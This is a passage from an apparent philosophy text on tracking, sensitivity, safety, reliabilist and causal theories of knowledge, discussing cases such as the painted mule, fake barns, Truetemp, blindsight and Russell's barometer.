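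The account also explains why David Hume found his doubts ridiculous after a few hours of dinner and backgammon. During the game he tracked the facts about the board, and he had to turn back to the sceptical possibilities to find something he did not track.

### The zebra and the mule

Dretske had rejected closure eleven years before Nozick, using a more everyday example. A visitor to a zoo sees a striped animal in a pen and believes that it is a zebra. If it had not been a zebra, it would have been something like a rhino and would have looked different, so its appearance is a conclusive reason for this belief. If it is a zebra, it is not a mule that the zoo has painted to look like one. But a painted mule would look just the same, and the visitor has not washed the animal or tested its DNA. Dretske concluded that the visitor knows that it is a zebra but does not know that it isn't a painted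 mule.

Dretske's explanation was that the visitor's reason for the first belief does not extend to the second. Peter Klein and others replied that it doesn't have to, because the first belief is itself a reason for the second. *Epistemic Closure*, Alspector-Kelly's encyclopaedia entry on the debate, sets out a better argument on Dretske's side. If the animal looks like a zebra, the visitor will conclude that it is one, and so that it isn't a painted mule. If it looks like anything else, he will conclude at once that it isn't a painted mule. He can therefore work out before he looks that he will reach the same answer whatever is in the pen, like Russell's boy who says "four" to everything. It is hard to see how he could learn anything this way.

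The zoo visitor may still know in some other way that the animal is not a painted mule. Perhaps he knew all along that zoos do not paint their mules, in which case closure holds, although his deduction added nothing. He cannot know it from the animal's appearance, which if anything slightly favours a painted mule, since a painted mule would look exactly like that. This seems the right account of the zoo case. It helps less with the brain in a vat, because a brain in a vat would have the same apparent memories of a world without vats.

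### What it costs to deny closure

Keith DeRose gave the name "abominable conjunctions" to sentences like "She knows that she has hands, but she doesn't know that she is not a handless brain in a vat." Alspector-Kelly replies that they are abominable only when people say them about themselves. In his example, he and his wife read on a timetable that their train leaves in half an hour. While she is getting coffee, he asks the clerk whether the timetable has changed, and learns that it hasn't. He would say that his wife knows when the train leaves, but not that she knows the timetable is unchanged, since only he has checked. The example is persuasive, but it does little to help Nozick, who wrote about himself that he knew he was sitting in Jerusalem and did not know that he was not in a tank on Alpha Centauri.

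John Hawthorne showed in 2004 how far the damage spreads. His argument has three lines:

- It is a zebra.
- So it is a zebra and not a painted mule.
- So it is not a painted mule.

The first two lines are equivalent, because no zebra is a mule, and the third is one of the two claims joined in the second. Anyone who says the visitor knows the first line but not the third must therefore deny either that knowing the first means knowing the second, or that knowing the second means knowing the third. Nozick denied the latter, so on his view someone can know two things together without knowing one of them. Dretske accepted both steps, and Alspector-Kelly concludes that Dretske's account, as written, is inconsistent.

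*Sensitivity*, a chapter of the book *Basic Knowledge and Conditions on Knowledge*, offers a reply to Hawthorne's argument. A woman believes, only because her head aches, that she has a headache and all her limbs. If this were false, it would most likely be because she had no headache, and then she would not believe it. She therefore meets the sensitivity condition, even though she can't learn from a headache whether she has all her limbs. As with Topey's stars and shoelace, the solution is to require that she meet the condition for each half separately. The visitor then fails to know that the animal is a zebra and not a painted mule, so Hawthorne's argument stops at its second line. But it is still odd that the visitor can know the first line and not the second when he can see that they are equivalent.

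DeRose hoped to keep sensitivity by making exceptions. You surely know that you are not an intelligent dog who always wrongly thinks that it has hands, even though you would still think you weren't one if you were. *In Defense of Sensitivity* (Black and Murphy 2007) explains that DeRose excuses such a belief because being that dog would not explain how you came to be wrong about your hands. Being in a vat would explain it, so he makes no exception for the vat. Black and Murphy answer with a handless creature convinced that it has hands by faulty sonar it cannot detect. The sonar explains the mistake, yet you know that you are not this creature either. They therefore count only explanations that involve the method you actually use. This handles the sonar case, but it may also excuse the belief of a woman with working eyes that she is not in a vat, since she does not form her beliefs through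 a scientist's electrodes.

### Barns, fake and red

*Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (Goldman 1976) describes a case in which the deceptive alternative is common, unlike vats and painted mules. Henry is driving through the country and sees a barn. Unknown to him, the district is full of papier-mâché façades that look exactly like barns from the road. Henry happens to be looking at a real barn, but most philosophers say that he doesn't know it is one. The sensitivity condition also implies that he doesn't know, as long as a façade might have stood there instead, because he would have taken it for a barn.

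Saul Kripke attacked this explanation in a lecture in the early 1980s and published the attack in 2011. Suppose the soil in this field could not support a façade. If the field had no barn, it would be empty and Henry would notice, so his belief that *this field* has a barn on it is sensitive. His belief that *the field in front of him* has a barn on it is not sensitive, because he could have stopped at a different field. Yet he has exactly the same evidence for both beliefs. Yablo (2013), reviewing Kripke's *Philosophical Troubles*, says that Kripke counted this among the greatest objections to Nozick's theory.

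In his best-known example, the barn façades in the district may be any colour but red, because nobody there can fake a red barn. Peg, who doesn't know this, sees a real red barn in good light. If it had not been a red barn, she would not have believed that it was, since nothing else there looks like one. But if it had not been a barn at all, it might have been a white façade, and she would have believed that it was a barn. So by the sensitivity condition, Peg can know that there is a red barn in front of her without knowing that there is a barn. Nobody would want to accept this result, even if Nozick could present his verdict on the vat as an insight.

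Fred Adams and Murray Clarke replied in 2005 that Kripke had forgotten about the methods by which beliefs are formed. *Tracking Theories of Knowledge* (Adams 2005) gives the reply in detail. Peg believes both that there is a barn and that there is a red barn from the look of a red barn. If there were no barn, she would not believe from that look that there was one, because in this district only red barns have it. She therefore knows both things. Similarly, Pam can know that a Beetle is a Volkswagen if she recognises it by its shape, even though she wrongly thinks that Saabs are luxury Volkswagens.

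Pam's case is more convincing, perhaps because Beetles look like Beetles everywhere, whereas it is a peculiarity of Peg's district that red barns are always real. Peg would have been just as confident in front of a white façade. Alspector-Kelly thinks that Peg doesn't know she is looking at a barn any more than Henry does, and that the reply is wrong to restore closure by granting her that knowledge.

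Yablo suggests a reading of the conditional that restores knowledge by deduction by denying that Peg knows the premise as well as the conclusion. "Without both parents' consent, Billy would not be allowed on the plane" normally means that either parent can stop him, even if his father would never refuse. Likewise, "If it had not been a red barn, Peg would have noticed" requires that she would have noticed if it had not been red, and also if it had not been a barn. She would not have noticed if it had not been a barn, so she knows neither that it is a red barn nor that it is a barn. This reading again requires her to track each part of what she believes, as Topey and *Sensitivity* concluded from other examples. It handles the red barn case but not the vat case, since "I have hands" has no part about vats.

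### Turning the conditional round

Many philosophers now prefer to give up sensitivity. Besides the trouble with closure, it seems to rule out some ordinary knowledge of things we have not checked, such as Ernest Sosa's knowledge that the rubbish he dropped down a chute has reached the basement. Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard have each proposed a version of the *safety condition*, which requires that the subject would not easily have believed *p* falsely. In Sosa's version, from 1999, the person would believe *p* only if *p* were true. In Williamson's, from 2000, a person who knows could not easily have been wrong in a similar case. Pritchard, who aims to exclude luck, requires that the belief be true in nearly all the nearby worlds where the person forms it in the same way.

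In elementary logic, "if *p* is false, S does not believe it" and "if S believes *p*, it is true" are equivalent, since each excludes only a false belief in *p*. The corresponding counterfactual conditionals differ because we evaluate them at different worlds. The table shows this for the woman's belief that she is not in a vat and for the guest who, whenever the thermostat reads "low", believes that the room is cold. Worlds lower in the table are less like the actual one.

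| | "I am not in a vat" | "The room is cold" |
|---|---|---|
| Actual world | true, believed | true, believed |
| Nearest different worlds | true, believed | false, not believed (warm room, good battery) |
| Other nearby worlds | true, believed | false, believed (warm room, flat battery) |
| Remote worlds | false, believed (she is in a vat) | not relevant |

To test for sensitivity, go down a column to the first "false", however far away it is, and see whether the person believes *p* there. To test for safety, look through the nearby worlds for "false, believed" and ignore the remote ones. The woman's belief is safe but not sensitive. The guest's is sensitive but not safe, which seems right, since he trusts a thermostat whose battery is often flat. (Like Nozick's adherence condition, safety has to cover other nearby worlds besides the actual one, or every true belief would pass.)

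On the safety account, the woman can therefore know both that she has hands and that she is not in a vat. She could easily have lost her hands, but not without noticing, and she could not easily have been in a vat. Closure holds here and the sceptic's first premise is false. However, her belief about the vat is safe only because being in a vat is a remote possibility, and it would be equally safe if she had got it from an astrologer. Safety theorists can say that knowledge requires more than safety. But as Alspector-Kelly points out, it is odd to defend knowledge by deduction with a condition that she would meet without deducing anything.

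Henry's belief fails both tests, because he could easily have stopped at a façade and taken it for a barn. Peg's case raises the same problem for safety as for sensitivity. In every nearby world where she believes that she sees a red barn, she is right, but in some nearby worlds where she believes that she sees a barn, she is looking at a white façade. So safety theorists need Adams and Clarke's reply as much as Nozick does.

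A harder test is the case of a woman who believes, before the draw, that her lottery ticket will lose. Her belief is not sensitive, for much the same reason Dretske gave for denying that the odds are conclusive. It is not safe either, since she would have won if a few balls had fallen differently. Both conditions therefore explain why she doesn't know that her ticket will lose.

But she also believes that she cannot afford a safari next week, and anyone who has seen her bank balance would say that she knows it. That belief is also false in the nearby world where she wins, so by the safety condition she doesn't know it as long as she holds a ticket. Her belief may still meet the sensitivity condition, if in the nearest world where she can afford the safari she has a better-paid job and knows it.

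Safety also depends too much on how the balls happen to lie. Suppose a ball she needs is stuck in the wire of the cage, so her ticket could not easily have won. Her belief that it will lose is now safe, but she has never heard of the stuck ball and seems to know no more than before. Jonathan Vogel's explanation is that her evidence is only statistical. She knows that a few tickets win and has no reason to think hers is special. But a man who left his car in bay 3b half an hour ago has the same sort of evidence that nobody has stolen it. Most of us think he knows where his car is. If so, closure implies that he knows nobody has stolen it.

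### Masks, multiplication and borrowed cars

Whether a belief is safe depends on which worlds count as nearby. Baumann (2008), in *Is Knowledge Safe?*, raises this question with a story about two Wild West bank robbers, Gottit and Nogood, who each rob banks in a perfect mask of the other. Frank sees a robber run out of the bank and takes him for Nogood, until the mask slips and he sees that it is Gottit. Baumann thinks that Frank clearly knows who the robber is. But Frank could easily have seen Nogood in his Gottit mask and taken him for Gottit, so his belief is not safe.

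A safety theorist might say that only worlds in which the mask slips are close enough to matter, but Baumann asks why. If worlds with Nogood in them are too remote just because Frank would be wrong there, every true belief is safe. If closeness depends on how good Frank's reasons seem to him, seeing Gottit's face gives him an excellent reason in either case. And if closeness depends on what he knows, the theory explains safety in terms of knowledge, which safety was supposed to explain. Baumann grants that this circle need not be vicious, but he doesn't find it illuminating.

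His demand for a rule is fair, but the counterexample is weaker than he thinks. Watching a mask slip to reveal a face is a different experience from just seeing a face, and Nogood's mask never slips. If Frank's method is to go by the face under a slipping mask, his belief is safe. This reply, like treating the look of a red barn as Peg's method, again raises the question of how finely to describe methods. A sensitivity account also needs this description of Frank's method, because if the robber had not been Gottit, he would have been Nogood in a Gottit mask, and Frank would have been fooled.

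Necessary truths cause a different problem. A man tosses a coin to choose between two answers to Russell's sum, and so comes to believe that 34521 times 19987 is 689,971,227. This is true in every possible world, so there is no nearby world in which he believes it falsely. His belief is therefore safe, but he doesn't know the answer. Pritchard replies that we should also consider the *other* beliefs he might easily have formed in the same way. Had the coin landed differently, he would have believed the wrong answer. This repair is sensible, and it also deals with Henry's field, since Henry could easily have stopped at another field and been wrong about that one. But it changes the safety condition, which no longer concerns only the belief that *p*.

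Safety does not always preserve closure either. Alspector-Kelly imagines a man who watches his Lamborghini on a monitor all day. He believes that the car is in its bay, and would not believe this if the monitor showed an empty bay. He infers that nobody has stolen it. But his friend, who is secretly a thief, might easily have asked to borrow the car, and the man would then have watched it leave while still believing that nobody had stolen it. So the inferred belief is unsafe, although the belief it rests on is safe. If we hold his method fixed, the inferred belief becomes safe, because in that nearby world he would not have inferred it from the car's being in its bay. Alspector-Kelly then changes the case so that the monitor fails and the man telephones his friend, who is out driving the car but assures him that it is still in its bay. Williamson answers that the method behind an inference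 includes the method behind its premise, but philosophers still disagree about this.

### Roush's conditional probabilities

Sherrilyn Roush's *Tracking Truth* (2005) returns to Nozick's idea but replaces his counterfactuals with probabilities. For someone to know *p* by tracking it, *p* must be true, she must believe it, and two conditional probabilities must be high:

- the probability that she does not believe *p*, given that *p* is false;
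- the probability that she believes *p*, given that *p* is true.

Roush adds a separate clause under which someone who knows *p*, and believes *q* because they see that it follows from *p*, also knows *q*, whether or not they track it. This lets her keep closure while accepting Nozick's point that tracking does not carry over to consequences.

Suppose that "high" means above 0.95, and that the guest's room is cold on 500 of 1,000 days. The thermostat reads "low" on all 500 cold days, so the second probability is 1. On the 500 warm days the battery is flat a tenth of the time, so he wrongly believes that the room is cold on 50 of them. The first probability is therefore 450/500, or 0.9, which is too low for him to know that the room is cold. If the owner changes the battery more often, so that it is flat only a fiftieth of the time, the first probability rises to 490/500, or 0.98, and on a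 cold day he knows. Under Dretske's definition, he has a conclusive reason even with the worse battery, because the definition depends only on the nearest warm day. Roush's condition also depends on the other warm days, in proportion to how often they occur.

If the better thermostat is moved to a house where the room is cold on only 10 days in 1,000, the guest is wrong on about 20 of the 990 warm days, so the first probability is still 0.98 and the second is still 1. But he believes the room is cold on about 30 days and is right on only 10. By Roush's two conditions he knows on each of those 10 days, even though most of his beliefs of this kind are false. The probability that the room is cold, given that he believes it is, is only a third. Safety, stated in terms of probability, would measure roughly this, and a defender could also require it to be high.

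The main objection is to the separate clause. The guest in the first house, with the better battery, reads "low" on a cold day and knows that the room is cold. He deduces that it is not a warm room with a flat battery, and so by the clause he knows that too. But he has never looked at the battery, and he would have made the same deduction in a warm room with a flat one. Roush can reply that the guest runs no extra risk of being wrong, because the conclusion is true whenever the premise is. But the same is true of the visitor who deduces that he isn't looking at a painted mule, and Dretske denied closure because that visitor had done nothing to find out whether he was.

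## The demand that a knower have concepts and reasons

On Roush's account, the guest can know that the room is cold without any idea how reliable the thermostat is. David Armstrong had gone further in *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973), comparing the knower to the instrument itself rather than to someone reading it.

Armstrong's model covers *non-inferential* knowledge, which a person does not work out from anything else she believes, such as knowing that it is raining when she feels drops on her face. Suppose a thermometer reads 20 degrees. If the room is at 15, the reading is like a false belief. If the room is at 20 but the mercury is stuck, the reading is like a belief that is true by luck. If the thermometer is sound, the laws of nature ensure that it reads 20 only when the room is at 20, and Armstrong held that a belief backed by laws in this way is knowledge. Mattey (2002), in *Chapter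 7, Externalism and the Truth Connection*, quotes Armstrong's requirement of a "law-like connection" between the belief and the fact, such that, given the belief, "it must be the case that p".

The connection need not hold everywhere. A mercury thermometer is useless below about −39 degrees, where mercury freezes. Armstrong therefore required only that the believer have some property, such as good eyesight in daylight, such that, by a law of nature, anyone who has it and forms such a belief is right. Choosing this property is as hard as choosing how finely to describe Nozick's methods. Mattey mentions John Pollock's point that human vision is unreliable in the universe at large, because it works properly only in the light of a yellow sun, and yellow suns are uncommon.

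Armstrong did not think thermometers know anything, since they have no beliefs. He claimed that a non-inferential belief needs only the right connection with the fact to count as knowledge, and that the believer need not know the connection exists.

### The authority of "This is green"

Seventeen years earlier, the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars considered a similar account, which he called the "thermometer view". On this view, someone who says "This is green" expresses knowledge if he has acquired a tendency to say it when, and only when, he is looking at something green in normal light. *Does Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?* (Sellars 1956) argues that this tendency is not enough for knowledge.

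Sellars agrees that a report must have authority, meaning that other people can infer from it that something green is there. A reliable speaker's reports have this authority, and so do a good thermometer's readings. But Sellars also requires the speaker to recognise the authority of his own report. The speaker must know that when he says "This is green" in normal light, there is generally something green in front of him. For that he needs the concepts of green and of saying that something is green, and some idea of which conditions are normal for seeing colours. So nobody can know one fact by observation without knowing many others. Sellars's reason is that when we call a state knowledge, we place it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, as well as describing it.

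This seems to lead to a regress. A boy learns that his reports are reliable from past occasions when he said "green" and the thing was green. If he had to know on those occasions that it was green, he must already have known that his reports were reliable. Sellars replies that the boy only has to remember *now* that those things were green, and need not have known it at the time. This stops the regress, but it has an odd consequence. Suppose he called a ball green at three, without yet knowing that it was, and remembers at ten that it was green. He then knows something about the ball that he didn't know when he was looking at it, although he has learned nothing more about it since.

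Robert Brandom, who developed Sellars's ideas, starts with things that have no concepts. Iron rusts in wet places and not in dry ones, so it sorts its surroundings into two kinds. A parrot trained to say "That's red" in front of red things does the same, and it might distinguish shades as well as a human observer does. But the parrot can't use the sentence in reasoning. A person who says that a tomato is red will also agree that it is coloured, will withdraw the remark if she finds that the tomato is green all over, and can give its colour as a reason for thinking it ripe. For Brandom, having the concept of red is being able to do these things, so the parrot's words express no belief and therefore no knowledge.

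Dretske denied that the learner driver's converter has a belief because it cannot learn, but that reason does not apply to the parrot, which has learned. Brandom's account also lets us conclude that when the man who seemed to believe only falsehoods says "yes", he means "no". We can tell this from how he reasons, without watching what he does.

It is less clear how much inference a concept requires. We could train the parrot to say "coloured" whenever it has said "red". Brandom would say this only adds another response, and that real inference belongs to a practice in which speakers ask each other for reasons and hold each other to what they have said. That answer excludes the parrot, but also babies and dogs, which most people think have some beliefs.

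### Truetemp and Norman

In 1990, Keith Lehrer described a man, Mr Truetemp, who has all the concepts he needs. A surgeon implants a tiny device in his head that measures the temperature accurately and causes him to have the corresponding thoughts. He doesn't know the device is there. He is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, but he accepts the thoughts and never checks a thermometer. One day he thinks that it is 104 degrees, and it is. Lehrer says that Truetemp surely doesn't know this, because he has no idea why the thought came to him or that such thoughts are nearly always correct.

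Truetemp is like Armstrong's thermometer, except that he has a mind. His belief about the temperature also tracks the fact and is safe, so if Lehrer is right that Truetemp doesn't know the temperature, neither tracking nor safety is enough for knowledge.

Laurence BonJour had published a similar case in 1980. Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain matters, but he has no evidence either way about whether clairvoyance is possible or whether he has it. One day his power makes him believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour is an *internalist*, which means he holds that everything needed to justify a belief must be cognitively accessible to the believer (quoted in Hauptli, 2013, *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's Structure of Empirical Knowledge*). BonJour asks whether Norman believes that he is clairvoyant. If he does, he has no reason to, so that belief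 is irrational and cannot support his belief about the President. If he doesn't, he should wonder where his conviction about the President came from, and give it up when he finds no answer.

BonJour also imagines that Norman has good but not conclusive evidence that the Attorney General is in Chicago. If Norman had to bet a fortune on where one of the two men is, it would be more reasonable to choose the Attorney General. Yet according to Armstrong's theory, he *knows* only where the President is. This makes the theory look odd, but it refutes the theory only if a person may always bet on what he knows, which an externalist can deny.

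Alvin Goldman, a leading reliabilist, replied that Norman has more evidence than BonJour allows. Norman has never noticed any sign that he has a special power, so he has some reason to think he lacks one, and therefore to distrust a conviction that has no apparent source.

Goldman later gave a different explanation, which Nagel (2012) examines in *Knowledge and Reliability*. On this account, people judge a belief by comparing how it was formed with familiar good methods, such as seeing, and bad ones, such as wishful thinking. Truetemp's method resembles none of the good ones, so people hesitate to say that he knows, even though he is reliable. Nagel objects that a case unlike anything familiar should leave people undecided, but many feel sure that Truetemp doesn't know. She argues that, as readers naturally understand the story, he is not reliable. The device makes him think of a temperature,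 and he accepts the thought although it puzzles him. Accepting puzzling thoughts without checking them is not a reliable way to form beliefs, even if the thoughts have all been true so far.

Lehrer wrote that the device also causes Truetemp to accept the thoughts. He could therefore answer that it makes Truetemp accept only thoughts about temperature, which are correct. Nagel allows that we can read the story this way with effort, but she thinks our verdicts are then unreliable, because we find it hard to represent someone who forms beliefs without monitoring himself. She may be right, but then no verdict on Truetemp could count against reliabilism, since she rejects the case on one reading and considers our verdict unreliable on the other.

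*Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) finds several reliabilist replies unsuccessful and proposes another based on *higher-order defeat*. In general, a belief suffers this kind of defeat when the believer has reason to doubt the way she formed it. A reliabilist who accepts this reply concedes to BonJour that the believer's own view of her belief can prevent it from being knowledge. But the believer needs no positive reason to trust her belief, so a baby or a dog can still know things.

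### What people say about Truetemp

Lehrer's argument relies on readers agreeing that Truetemp doesn't know the temperature. Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg tested whether students agree in 2008. In their version, a falling rock rewires Charles's brain so that he is always right about the temperature. He doesn't know about the change, and he correctly believes that his room is 71 degrees. The students rated how far they agreed that he knows this, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some had just read about a clear case of knowledge, in which a chemist learns from a leading journal that mixing two disinfectants produces poisonous gas. Others had just read about a man who correctly believes that a coin will land heads because he has a "special feeling", which is right about half the time.

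After reading about the chemist, the students were less willing to say that Charles knew, and after reading about the coin they were more willing. In 2010 Jennifer Wright reported a similar pattern in two experiments with yes-or-no answers. Knobe (2021) recalls that philosophers gave early studies of this kind enormous attention, because arguments from imaginary cases look weak if people's verdicts depend on what they have just read.

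A later team ran simpler versions of the three experiments online, with 1,626, 740 and 555 participants, counting only people who understood the story and had no philosophy degree.

| | Truetemp case alone | After clear knowledge | After clear non-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swain and colleagues, mean rating | 2.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Repeat | 3.61 | 3.47 | 3.53 |
| Wright's first experiment, "yes" | not reported | 40% | 55% |
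| Repeat | 39% | 41% | 57% |
| Wright's second experiment, "yes" | not reported | 57% | 84% |
| Repeat | 61% | 65% | 68% |

Only the repeat of Wright's first experiment found a substantial effect of order. Participants said yes more often after the coin story and after a fake-barn story (52 per cent), although the barn story had produced the fewest yeses in Wright's experiment (26 per cent). Three further replications, one in Polish and two in English, found no effect of order on the ratings. The original effect is therefore doubtful and a poor basis for a general distrust of imaginary cases.

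The column for people who read only the Truetemp case shows a different problem for Lehrer. Wright's second experiment used almost the same wording as Lehrer, with the surgeon and the device, and in the repeat 61 per cent of these people said that Charles knew. Only 39 per cent said so in the version with the falling rock. So the choice of story made more difference than the order did, and neither figure supports Lehrer's "surely not".

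The surveys cannot show whether the majority is right. Some respondents may have meant only that Charles had the right temperature. Mattey points out that Lehrer accepted this use of "know", even for a lucky guess. But Lehrer was analysing the more demanding state of knowing that one's information is *correct*, and respondents asked simply whether Charles knows could have meant either.

### Plovers and chicken-sexers

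Ernest Sosa made a similar distinction between two grades of knowledge. *Animal knowledge* requires a true belief that comes from a competent response to the world, even without reflection. *Reflective knowledge* also requires some understanding of how one came by the belief and why it is likely to be true. Truetemp could then have animal knowledge of the temperature but not reflective knowledge. Mattey thinks the distinction makes the debate between internalists and externalists sterile, because both sides are arguing about unqualified knowledge and there is no such thing.

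Hilary Kornblith argued in *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature* (2002) that the knowledge animals have is the only kind there is, and that biologists study it. When a fox comes near its nest, a piping plover drags one wing as though it were broken and leads the fox away. The plover's belief that a fox is nearby is enough to explain what it does on one occasion, since a false belief would have the same effect. But to explain how plovers came to have this ability, we must add that such beliefs are usually true and that the birds form them reliably. Kornblith counts these reliably formed true beliefs as knowledge, and holds that human knowledge is of the same kind.

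He also doubts that reflection makes beliefs more reliable. If a belief needs checking, so does the belief that it has passed the check. And people are often wrong about their own reasons. In a study Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. People can therefore offer reasons that had nothing to do with their judgement, though reasons can still improve a judgement, as they do when someone checks a proof.

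Sosa's distinction does not settle Kornblith's dispute with Brandom either. Brandom denies that the plover has any beliefs, so for him it cannot have even the lower grade of knowledge. But he makes a large concession about people. Philosophers tell of chicken-sexers who can sort newly hatched chicks by sex without knowing how they do it. (The story exaggerates. In 1987 Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar gave beginners brief instructions on what shape to look for, and their accuracy with photographs rose from about 60 to 84 per cent.) Brandom accepts that a reliable sexer who believes a chick is male can know it, even if he can give no reason and does not realise he is reliable. Someone who knows how reliable the sexer is can supply the reason, by arguing from "he says it is male" to "it is male".

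Sellars required the speaker himself to recognise his authority, so Brandom is giving up that requirement. Brandom seems committed to saying that Truetemp knows too, since anybody who knew about the device could rely on him. He insists only that such cases must be exceptions, because he thinks nobody would have beliefs if nobody could ever give a reason for anything.

Brandom also argues that reliability depends on who is assessing it. Suppose Henry's district is full of fake barns, but the surrounding county has very few. He is unreliable about barns in the district and reliable in the county, and Brandom thinks the facts themselves don't determine which area to use. Zalabardo (2017), in *Inferentialism and knowledge*, replies that this does not undermine an account of non-inferential knowledge that defines tracking by conditional probabilities, as Roush's does. Such an account still needs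 a way to fix the probabilities. The chance that Henry will believe he sees a barn when there isn't one depends on how many façades he might come across, which depends in turn on where he might have been driving.

### Guessing what one cannot see

Norman is imaginary, but some people with brain damage resemble him in one respect. In 1974 Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues described a patient, D.B., who was blind in the left half of his visual field after surgeons removed part of his visual cortex. He said he saw nothing there, but when asked to guess, he could point to lights and tell horizontal lines from vertical ones. He was astonished when the experimenters showed him the results. Weiskrantz called the ability *blindsight*.

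In 2007 Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey gave another patient, G.Y., a version of Norman's bet. On each of 200 trials, G.Y. said whether a pattern had appeared in his blind field, then placed a small or a large stake on his answer. He was right about 70 per cent of the time, when chance would have given 50 per cent, but he placed the large stake on only about half of his correct answers. He could have won more by always betting high. It looks as though he could not tell his correct guesses from his wrong ones, though he might also have faintly seen the patterns and bet cautiously because he disliked losing money.

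Critics have raised the same doubt about blindsight in general. Someone who sees something very faint may say "no" when asked whether he saw anything, and still do well when he has to guess. Psychologists separate how sensitive an observer is from how willing he is to say yes. They measure sensitivity by

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a proportion into the corresponding number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose a man says "yes" on 16 per cent of the trials with a stimulus and 2 per cent of those without. He denies seeing the stimulus 84 per cent of the time, but his *d′* is about 1.06. On the standard model, if he had to say which of two intervals contained the stimulus, he would be right about 77 per cent of the time. He would look like a case of blindsight, although he might just be a cautious man with poor eyesight.

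Paul Azzopardi and Cowey tested this explanation on G.Y. in 1997 by measuring *d′* in both kinds of task. People with normal sight who looked at faint stimuli were about equally sensitive in both, but G.Y. was more sensitive when he had to choose. This result counts against simple caution, but it does not entirely exclude faint conscious vision, because a patient whose standard for saying "yes" varies from trial to trial would show a similar difference.

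Evidence for blindsight can also depend on how patients are asked about what they see. In 2008 Morten Overgaard and colleagues had a patient, G.R., rate her experience on a four-step scale instead of saying only whether she had seen the stimulus. Her yes-or-no answers had suggested blindsight, but her ratings on the scale rose with her accuracy, and that evidence disappeared. Ian Phillips argued in 2021 that blindsight in general is severely degraded conscious vision that patients are reluctant to report. His explanation fits G.R. well but is harder to apply to G.Y., and the dispute continues.

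Even if the patients see nothing consciously, they differ from Norman because they are only guessing, while he has a belief. Armstrong can therefore agree that they don't know what is in front of them, because they have no belief for the law-like connection to support. The experiments show that differential response can guide a person's answers without producing a belief. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a "super-blindsighter" who has learned to prompt himself, so that the thought that there is an X in his blind field just comes to him and he trusts it. Such a patient would be a real case like Norman's, but no one has found one.

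D.B.'s case raises a question for Sellars. Once D.B. saw his results, he knew that his answers were reliable signs of what was in his blind field. If he had then come to believe his answers without working anything out, he would have met Sellars's conditions for observational knowledge while still insisting that he saw nothing.

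## Facts that cannot be perceived

The lights D.B. pointed to were acting on his eyes, but nobody's eyes can respond now to a birth in 1872, tomorrow's storm or the number seven. Russell had facts like these in mind when he denied that knowing a fact beyond the senses is differential response to that fact. We can read his denial causally, as the claim that the fact does not help to cause the belief, or counterfactually, as the claim that the belief would be the same if the fact were otherwise. The two readings give different results for the Easter calendar, because the date of Easter doesn't cause the print, but the print would have been different if the date had been different.

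### Lava and birthdays

In 1967, Alvin Goldman proposed that someone knows an empirical fact if and only if that fact is causally connected in an appropriate way with his believing it. Such connections can involve perception, memory or inference. For example, a walker infers from solidified lava in the fields that the mountain above him erupted centuries ago. The eruption left the lava, and seeing the lava led him to his conclusion.

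Goldman then changes the story. After the eruption somebody removed all the lava, and a century later somebody else, who had never heard of the eruption, scattered lava there to make it look as if there had been one. The walker's belief is still true, but he doesn't know, because the eruption is no longer a cause of his belief. His belief also fails the sensitivity condition, since the second person would have scattered lava even if the mountain had never erupted. It fails the safety condition too if that person could easily have chosen a mountain that had never erupted.

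Suppose instead that the second person found the original lava in a barn and scattered it. The eruption is now a cause of the walker's belief, and without it there would have been no lava to scatter, so the belief is sensitive. Goldman can still deny that the walker knows there was an eruption, because he also required anyone who infers a fact to reconstruct the important links in the causal chain correctly, and the walker is unaware of the barn. This requirement brings the theory somewhat closer to Sellars's view, since the walker must now have a roughly true account of why his evidence is there.

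Russell's knowledge of when he was born resembles the walker's knowledge of the eruption. He contrasted habits, such as giving the date when asked, with a fuse, where the explosion is only a late stage of one continuous process. But his birth still helped cause his answer, because the people who taught him the date had learned it from others who were there, or from a record those others made. If he had been born a day later, he would have grown up giving a different date. When a fact has no such link to us, we usually don't know it. For example, nobody knows how many sparrows sat on Socrates's roof on the morning he died, because the sparrows left no trace.

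In some cases, you can know a fact that had no effect on you. If you remember that a fire was burning in your grate last night, you can know that smoke went up the chimney, even though you never saw the smoke. On Goldman's account, this is because the fire caused both the smoke and your belief in it.

### The falling glass

Goldman also allowed a fact and a belief to be connected through a common cause, so his account covers knowledge of the future, even though future events can't cause present beliefs. If a man tells you on Sunday that he means to go into town on Monday, his intention causes both your belief that he will go and the trip itself.

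Russell's barometer works in the same way. Suppose a depression (a region of low pressure) is approaching on 200 days out of 1,000. On those 200 days, the barometer falls 90 per cent of the time and a storm follows 90 per cent of the time. On the other 800 days, both rates are 5 per cent. Suppose also that the barometer's fall and the storm are independent within each group of days. The barometer then falls before a storm on 0.9 × 0.9 × 200 = 162 days with a depression and 0.05 × 0.05 × 800 = 2 days without one. We can work out the other combinations in the same way.

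| | Storm next day | No storm next day |
|---|---|---|
| Glass falls | 164 days | 56 days |
| Glass does not fall | 56 days | 724 days |

A storm follows on 164 of the 220 days when the barometer falls, or about 75 per cent, but on only 7 per cent of the others. The reading therefore depends statistically on tomorrow's storm. But on days with a depression, a storm follows 90 per cent of the time whether the barometer falls (162 of 180 days) or not (18 of 20). On days without one, the figure is 5 per cent either way. The depression accounts for the whole correlation, and pumping air away from the barometer would make it fall without bringing on a storm. Dretske, who required a probability of 1 but did not require the fact to cause the signal, called this kind of connection a ghost channel.

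A sailor who understands depressions sees the barometer fall and believes that a storm is coming. On Goldman's theory, she knows this on 162 of the 164 days when she is right, and is right by coincidence on the other two. A shipmate who thinks that falling mercury causes storms expects them on the same days but never knows, because he has the causal chain wrong. The sailor is wrong on 56 of the 220 days when she expects a storm, so she could easily be wrong, and her belief is not safe. Even with a perfect barometer, which fell if and only if a depression was coming, she would be wrong on 20 days in 200, because some depressions bring no storm.

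### Reasoning from tomorrow to today

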